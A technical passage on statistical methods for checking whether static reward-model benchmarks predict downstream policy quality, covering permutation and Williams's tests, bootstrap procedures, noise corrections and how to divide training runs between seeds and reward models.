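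A restricted permutation test addresses a narrower question that small studies can sometimes answer. It shuffles downstream scores only within families, so differences between families cannot produce a low p-value by themselves. The number of orderings is the product of the factorials of the family sizes. *PRMB*'s nine models, in families of five, three and one, would have 5! × 3! × 1! = 720 orderings instead of 362,880.

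*Personalized RewardBench* has two families of three reward models, so shuffling within families allows 3! × 3! = 36 orderings. The observed ρ for best-of-N is 0.257, and 16 of the 36 orderings give a ρ at least that high. The one-sided p-value is therefore 44%, compared with 33% when the shuffles ignore families. Even a perfect order within both families would have a one-sided p-value of 1/36 = 2.8%. A two-sided test on the average within-family ρ would also count the complete reversal and give 5.6%, so no result from this panel could pass that test at the 5% level.

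### Testing whether one metric beats another

When two static metrics are tested on the same reward models, their coefficients are calculated from the same downstream scores and affected by the same unusual models. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap doesn't account for this shared data, so the test should be of the difference between the coefficients.

Williams's test does this for Pearson's r. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two metrics with the downstream scores, and r₁₂ the correlation between the metrics. Then

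t = (r₁ − r₂) √{(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / [2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³/4]}

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

and t follows Student's distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom if the scores are normal. For *R-Align* on HelpSteer3, r₁ is 0.947 for the Fidelity Score, r₂ is 0.366 for label accuracy, and r₁₂ is 0.26, calculated from the published scores. With seven models, t is 2.48 on four degrees of freedom, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.034 and a two-sided one of 0.069. Many readers would expect a gap of 0.58 to be overwhelming evidence. Moreover, RRM-32B makes the assumption of normal scores doubtful.

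A permutation test instead assumes that if the two metrics are equally good, their scores are interchangeable. The test first standardises both metrics, then swaps their scores at random and recalculates the difference. Deutsch and colleagues describe three versions. Perm-Systems swaps all the scores of a system, Perm-Inputs swaps all the scores for an input, and Perm-Both swaps the scores of individual summaries.

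With seven models, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to choose which models have their two static scores swapped. For *R-Align*, the difference in r is the average, across models, of the gap between the two standardised static scores multiplied by the standardised downstream score. RRM-32B, using its inferred downstream average, contributes 0.587 to the total of 0.581, and the other six contributions nearly cancel out. With the standardisation held fixed, 34 of the 128 swaps give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p is 27%.

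The p-value is so high because one model accounts for the whole difference. Half of the swaps leave RRM-32B unchanged, and in about half of those the other six models contribute at least as much as they actually did. Williams's test and the permutation test use the same seven points, but a single outlier can more easily produce a significant result in Williams's test.

#### What the power simulation leaves open

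Deutsch and colleagues compared the tests by scoring summaries with ROUGE-1 and with a degraded version that used only a random share of each summary's words. They then counted how often each test detected that the full version was better. Perm-Both did so most often on the 16 systems of SummEval. The paired bootstrap and Williams's test had almost no power at the system level, however small the share of words.

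Williams's test has more power when correlations are high. In a 2019 machine translation competition, where metrics correlated with human ratings at about 0.9 on average, it found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. After Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations to an average of 0.6, it found only three. Validation studies of reward models often report correlations nearer to 0.6, so a non-significant Williams test is weak evidence that two metrics are equally good.

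Perm-Both has high power, but it can produce false positives when the aim is to generalise to new reward models. Swapping individual items makes each model's two averages nearly identical mixtures of both metrics. With enough items, the shuffled differences shrink towards zero however few models there are, so almost any observed difference becomes significant. The simulation included only cases with a real difference, so it could not measure how often these false positives occur.

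Perm-Both also requires scores from both metrics on the same items. That is possible for label accuracy and the Fidelity Score on HelpSteer3, but not for two benchmarks with different prompts. Swapping whole models works in either case and takes the number of models into account. It is the safer test for a claim that one benchmark predicts policy quality better than another, although it will rarely give a significant result with a small panel of models.

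### A procedure for ten reward models

The procedure below requires scores for individual prompts, and a static metric and coefficient chosen in advance. If researchers trained several policies per reward model, step 4 should also draw, with replacement, as many runs as were trained for each model and average their results.

```
INPUT
  S[i][p]    static result of reward model i on prompt p
  D[i][q]    downstream result of reward model i on prompt q
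  family[i]  family of reward model i, fixed before the analysis

rho(x, y) = Pearson correlation of midranks(x) and midranks(y)

1. COEFFICIENT
   x[i] = mean of S[i];  y[i] = mean of D[i]
   r = rho(x, y)

2. PERMUTATION TEST
   for each of the 3,628,800 orderings y' of y:
       count it if |rho(x, y')| >= |r|   (allow for rounding)
   p = count / 3,628,800

3. FISHER INTERVAL
   se = sqrt((1 + r^2/2) / 7)
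   limits = tanh(atanh(r) - 1.96 se), tanh(atanh(r) + 1.96 se)

4. JOINT BOOTSTRAP, 10,000 times
   draw 10 models with replacement, the same for S and D
   draw static prompts with replacement, shared by all models
   draw downstream prompts with replacement, shared by all models
   recompute the means and midranks, then store rho
   if all values in either list are equal, count it as undefined
   plot a histogram; take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles

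5. INFLUENCE
   for each model: remove it, rank again, store rho
   keep the lowest and highest values and the models' names

6. FAMILIES, if any has two or more members
   repeat step 2, shuffling y only within families
   repeat step 4, drawing whole families
   with fewer than about six families, list the outcomes
   instead of reporting percentiles

7. SECOND METRIC, if there is one
   repeat steps 4 and 5 for the difference between the two
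   coefficients, using the same draws for both metrics
   standardise both metrics and go through all 1,024 ways
   to swap them model by model
   p = share of swaps with a difference at least as extreme
```

The comparison in steps 2 and 7 must be "at least as extreme", not "more extreme". The published pseudocode for Perm-Both counts only strictly larger differences. This hardly matters for averages over many summaries, but rank coefficients take few values in a small panel, so equal results are common. For a single metric that orders five models perfectly, the same rule would give a one-sided p-value of 0 instead of 1/120.

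A report of the result could read as follows (the values are invented): "Across ten reward models from seven families, static accuracy and best-of-16 quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 (95% Fisher interval 0.04 to 0.93; two-sided permutation p = 0.03). Both the interval and the p-value assume that the models are independent. A joint bootstrap over models and prompts gave an interval of −0.08 to 0.95. Leaving out one model at a time gave correlations from 0.61 (without model C) to 0.82 (without model H)."

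## What larger panels and less noisy scores add

Resampling measures the uncertainty of a correlation but does not reduce it. Researchers can reduce it by adding reward models, which lowers the model sampling error, or by scoring the existing ones more precisely.

### 113 reward models with best-of-N

The best-of-N experiment by Malik and colleagues has the largest panel, with 113 reward models. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations: GSM8K and MATH (maths), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (factual knowledge), IFEval (precise instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (general requests). Each reward model picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers graded those picks. The average benchmark score and the average downstream score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. The panel could be this large because no reward model needed a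 training run.

The benchmark's factuality domain had the highest correlation with downstream results, and its maths domain predicted the maths and programming evaluations especially well. Two other domains, Focus (staying on topic) and Ties (treating equally correct answers alike), had lower correlations, as did two of the evaluations, IFEval and PopQA. According to Malik and colleagues, none of the evaluations directly measures what Focus and Ties test, and IFEval and PopQA also correlate less with the other evaluations. With 113 independent models, the standard error is about 0.02 for a correlation of 0.87 and 0.07 for one of 0.5, so such differences are less likely to be due to luck than they were with PPE's nine reward models.

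The 113 models are not fully independent, because the study mixes published reward models with others that the researchers trained from a few base models and datasets. If the models formed 15 equal-sized families with correlations of 0.8 within each family on both scores, they would count as about 22 independent models. Under this pessimistic assumption, the interval for the 0.87 correlation would widen from 0.82–0.91 to roughly 0.71–0.95, which still indicates a strong relationship.

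The panel also has a wide range of benchmark scores. The same relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.51 among reward models with a third of that spread, according to the formula for restricted range in the section on families. That figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between several good reward models.

The 0.87 correlation applies to a policy that still makes many mistakes. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of those models' 16 answers were correct. Good and bad reward models then got similar results, and the downstream evaluations no longer correlated with one another. A weaker policy was therefore a sensible choice for telling reward models apart.

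### Why the result does not carry over to PPO

Malik and colleagues also published best-of-16 scores for the 17 reward models in their PPO experiment, so we can check whether best-of-N can stand in for training. The coefficients below are calculated from those scores. As before, "matched" reward models share the policy's lineage and were trained with normal labels on data that include the Tulu preferences.

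| Reward models included | n | ρ, benchmark and best-of-16 | ρ, best-of-16 and PPO | r, best-of-16 and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Matched and mismatched | 14 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.54 |
| All, with three trained on flipped labels | 17 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.85 |

The benchmark predicts best-of-16 results fairly well in every group, but best-of-16 results do not predict PPO results. The r of 0.85 for all 17 models comes from the deliberately bad reward models, which do badly with both methods. Best-of-N can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but this experiment gives no evidence that it can choose between decent ones.

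Best-of-N depends only on which of 16 answers scores highest, not by how much, while PPO also uses the size of the differences between scores. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that the variance of a reward model's scores for the same prompt affects how well training works. PPO also changes the policy, which can then write answers unlike any the reward model judged in the best-of-N test.

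### A high correlation can still miss the best model

A correlation summarises the whole ranking, but a developer usually wants the top model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same preference data and tuning the learning rate for each. They then compared each reward model's RewardBench accuracy with its base model's results on 33 common benchmarks. The study did not train any policies, so its outcome is a static metric, but the statistical problem is the same.

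Several benchmarks had Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.8 or more with RewardBench accuracy. The best was ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Ahrabian and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the k best reward models that a benchmark places in its own top k:

coverage(k) = (number of models in both top-k lists) / k

They kept only the benchmarks with coverage of at least 0.4 for the top five and 0.7 for the top ten, and still found the overlap at the top too low for choosing a base model. The first threshold is lenient, since a random ranking of 40 models would get at least two of the top five right 11% of the time.

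Two scores can be highly correlated and still disagree about which models are best. If both scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, their top fives out of 40 models will have only about three models in common on average. Two models a quarter of a standard deviation apart on the benchmark will be in the same order on the other score 59% of the time, compared with 83% if they are a full standard deviation apart.

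Under the same assumption, there is a simple formula for the quality of the model that a developer picks. If M is the expected lead of the best of n models over the average, in standard deviations, the model with the highest static score has an expected lead of

r × M

A metric with r = 0.8 therefore gives 80% of the improvement that a perfect metric would. For 40 models, M is 2.16, so the chosen model is on average 0.43 standard deviations worse than the best one. A developer can use such a metric to draw up a shortlist, then compare the shortlisted models directly.

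Ahrabian and colleagues tried to improve the selection by combining predictors in a regression. The final model used the number of parameters and scores on four benchmarks: two for programming, one for toxic language, and one for instruction following. Its overlap with the true top five to ten was on average 18% higher than that of the best single benchmark. But they fitted it to all 40 reward models and measured the overlap on the same 40. They had used cross-validation only to choose the regression settings, so the improvement could be smaller for new base models.

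### Ten models as a minimum

Researchers who compare benchmarks also have the problem of small panels. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 40 benchmarks and found that overlooked choices of method can change how well two benchmarks seem to agree. They also released BenchBench, a software package that standardises these comparisons. A later version of the paper is titled *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*.

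*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) summarises other researchers' advice to use at least ten models with a range of performance levels. Correlations from smaller sets vary substantially depending on which models are included. Agreement also depends on whether researchers compare the whole ranking or only the top.

Ten models is a low minimum for validating a static metric, because the confidence intervals at that size are wide. The advice to include a range of performance levels suits testing whether a metric can separate weak models from strong ones, but studying how to choose between strong models requires a panel of strong models.

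Dementaviciute and colleagues followed the advice when they ranked 15 language models with nine automated tests of persuasiveness. They give a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero, which matches the formula 1/√(n − 1). The eight tests with reliable scores had a mean pairwise ρ of only 0.25, with an interval over models from 0.00 to 0.50. The mean was 0.35 among the ten models they ran locally and 0.00 among the five frontier models. The tests generally ranked the smallest models as the least persuasive, but their rankings of the most capable models differed.

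Epoch AI, a research organisation, requires a pair of benchmarks to have only five models in common, rather than ten, to be included in its correlation analysis. For a pair with exactly five, only a perfect rank correlation would be significant in a two-sided test.

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 models to measure the agreement between 15 benchmarks and calls an average Kendall's τ above 0.7 high consistency. With 11 models, the interval for a single τ of 0.7 is 0.36 to 0.88. The models come from four families and range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so model size alone could produce much of the agreement. The paper also computes a "stability score" by resampling the test questions while keeping the models the same, so the score measures only item noise.

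### How noise lowers a correlation

Noise in the scores usually pulls a correlation towards zero. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use the standard theory of reliability to describe this. In a validation study, the reliability of the downstream scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between reward models:

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/K)

Here τ² is the variance of the true scores across reward models, σ² is the variance between repeated training runs with the same reward model, and K is the number of runs averaged. (This τ has nothing to do with Kendall's.) The observed correlation is then roughly

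r observed ≈ r true × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose the true correlation between static accuracy and policy quality is 0.8. The true accuracies of the reward models have a standard deviation of 4 points, and testing each on 1,000 prompts adds an error of about 1.4 points. The static reliability is therefore 16/(16 + 1.9) ≈ 0.90. The true quality of the policies has a standard deviation of 1 point, and training with a new random seed changes the result by a standard deviation of 1 point as well. With one run per reward model, the downstream reliability is 0.5, and the study should expect a correlation of

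0.8 × √(0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

Testing the reward models on ten times as many prompts would raise this only to 0.56, because the static scores were already reliable. Averaging three training runs per reward model would raise it to 0.66.

In real studies, training noise can be larger than the differences between reward models. Two of the nine matched reward models in the PPO experiment have the same base model, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, so they presumably differ only in their random seeds. Their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two thirds as large as the range among all nine. From this one pair, a rough estimate of the variance between repeated runs is 0.32, while the total variance of the nine policies' scores is only 0.15, so the estimated reliability is below zero.

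The PPO scores may be too noisy to rank these nine similar reward models, so the correlations with PPO results are not good evidence against the benchmark or best-of-N. In best-of-16, the same two reward models scored 53.6 and 53.0, while all nine ranged from 48.0 to 53.8. The same rough calculation gives these scores a reliability of about 0.94, which helps explain why the benchmark correlates better with best-of-N results.

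### When it is safe to correct for noise

Spearman's 1904 correction estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of x × reliability of y). It works if the reliabilities are known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them, and dividing by an estimate close to zero can give an absurd result. Li and Ni applied the correction to two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network to learn. They analysed each of 100 image classes separately, with two training seeds, and in 70 of the classes the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value.

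Estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate seeds provably does not solve the problem. Under mild conditions, the estimated reliability has a real chance of being just above zero, and the mean squared error of the correction is infinite.

Their alternative corrects the correlation only if both reliabilities pass a significance test at the 10% level. It then divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which keeps the correction small when the reliabilities are uncertain. If either reliability fails the test, the method returns the correlation labeled as uncorrected. The table shows simulations with a true correlation of 0.4, three replicates per unit and a reliability of 0.2 for both averages.

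| Units | Mean squared error, uncorrected | Mean squared error, Li and Ni's method | Share of cases left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 12% |

The units in a validation study are reward models, and most panels have fewer than the 20 in the first row. With nine reward models and three training runs each, an estimated reliability would have to exceed about 0.51 to pass the test. If the reliability were 0.8 and the static scores were exact, the textbook correction would raise an observed correlation from 0.5 to 0.56, and Li and Ni's method would raise it to 0.52. Both changes are much smaller than the width of the Fisher interval for r, which runs from −0.25 to 0.87.

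The correction is more useful for checking whether noise explains a low correlation. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that it raised the average agreement between persuasion tests only from 0.25 to 0.29, so they could rule out sampling noise as the main reason for the disagreement. The correction did not address the uncertainty from having only 15 models.

Noise can also raise a correlation if it affects both scores in the same direction. This can happen if a study compares training recipes instead of finished reward models, because a lucky seed can give a recipe both a more accurate reward model and a better policy. In Li and Ni's simulations with two seeds, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of the two measures added 0.15 to the estimate. They recommend taking each measure from a different seed. For recipes, that means training two reward models with each recipe, testing one on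 the static metric and training a policy with the other.

### More seeds or more reward models

A study limited to 30 training runs can use 30 reward models once each, or fewer reward models several times each. The table continues the example with a true correlation of 0.8 and a single-run reliability of 0.5. It uses Pearson's r and assumes the reward models are independent.

| Reward models | Runs per model | Downstream reliability | Expected r | 95% interval around it | Power |
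|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.22 to 0.75 | 87% |
| 15 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.15 to 0.86 | 71% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.04 to 0.91 | 55% |
| 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | −0.27 to 0.96 | 31% |

Repeated runs give a higher coefficient but weaker evidence. The design with six reward models has the highest expected correlation, but it would fail to detect the relationship more than two thirds of the time.

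More models are the better choice at other levels of noise too. The strength of the evidence grows roughly with n times the square of the observed correlation. If R is the total number of runs and q the reliability of a single run, then n = R/K, and this quantity is proportional to

R × q / [1 + (K − 1)q]

which is highest for K = 1, whatever the value of q. Averaging more runs improves each score, but with diminishing returns, while every additional independent reward model adds a new point.

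This calculation assumes that adding another reward model is no harder than adding another seed. But suitable reward models can run out, especially for PPO, and another variant from a family already in the panel may add little. In those cases, repeating runs is a reasonable use of the remaining budget.

A few repeated runs are also needed to measure how noisy training is. One option is to train once with every reward model and a second time with five of them. This gives only a rough estimate, because with five pairs the 95% interval for the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. But it can show that the noise is as large as the differences between reward models, in which case the ranking means little.

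Dementaviciute and colleagues planned their sample sizes by running a pilot of five models on 20 items per test, then calculating how many items would give a reliability of 0.90. The number needed is nine times the ratio of the noise variance to the true variance. In the example above, the two variances are equal, so reaching 0.90 would take nine training runs per reward model. This target is realistic for test items but rarely for training runs.

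### When only a few training runs are affordable

A study with money for only six or ten training runs cannot estimate a correlation precisely, but it can still answer narrower questions. For example, it can train many cheap reward models and vary one factor at a time. Malik and colleagues trained 120, varying the base model, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs. Among their best reward models for each combination, those trained only on the Tulu data were 8.5 to 12.9 points more accurate on factuality than those trained only on the Skywork data, across all five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This consistent difference is easier to interpret than a correlation across unrelated models, even though three of the base models are versions of the same one. Researchers could use best-of-N to test whether the Tulu-trained models also select more factual answers.

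A panel of newly trained reward models may not represent the models that other developers publish. Malik and colleagues found that the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less on external models than on the team's own. They suspect that developers had tuned the external models to the old benchmark. A study using only newly trained models would have missed this problem.

If the practical question is which of two reward models to train with, the most direct method is to train policies with both. With K runs for each, the 95% interval for the difference between their average scores is

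difference ± t × s × √(2/K)

where s is the standard deviation between runs and t comes from Student's distribution with 2(K − 1) degrees of freedom. If s is 0.5 points, three runs each give a margin of ±1.1 points and five runs each give ±0.7. All policies should answer the same test prompts, so that differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. The result is an effect in points, which a developer can weigh against the cost of switching.

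The matched pairs in *R-Align* are comparisons of this kind, and the new training method scores 2.1 and 2.3 points higher in them. The noise between runs determines whether either difference is convincing by itself. If the standard deviation between runs were known to be 0.5 points, the margin on a difference between two single runs would be ±1.4 points. If it were 1 point, the margin would be ±2.8, and neither difference would be convincing alone.

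A comparison can also change with the algorithm or starting policy. Li and Ni recommend averaging over factors that a result doesn't name, such as the random seed, and reporting results separately for each setting of the other factors. In one of their tests, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average puts Qwen2 ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni name a winner only if the intervals for all settings lie entirely on the same side of zero. For reward models, best-of-N and PPO results should therefore stay separate.

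Researchers can also test a static metric with several paired comparisons. With ten training runs, they could compare five pairs of reward models, each pair similar in size and base model but with very different static scores. If the pairs are independent, a useless metric has a 1 in 32 chance of predicting the better policy in all five pairs and a 6 in 32 chance of doing so in at least four. Five pairs can therefore only confirm a metric that is nearly always right about large differences.
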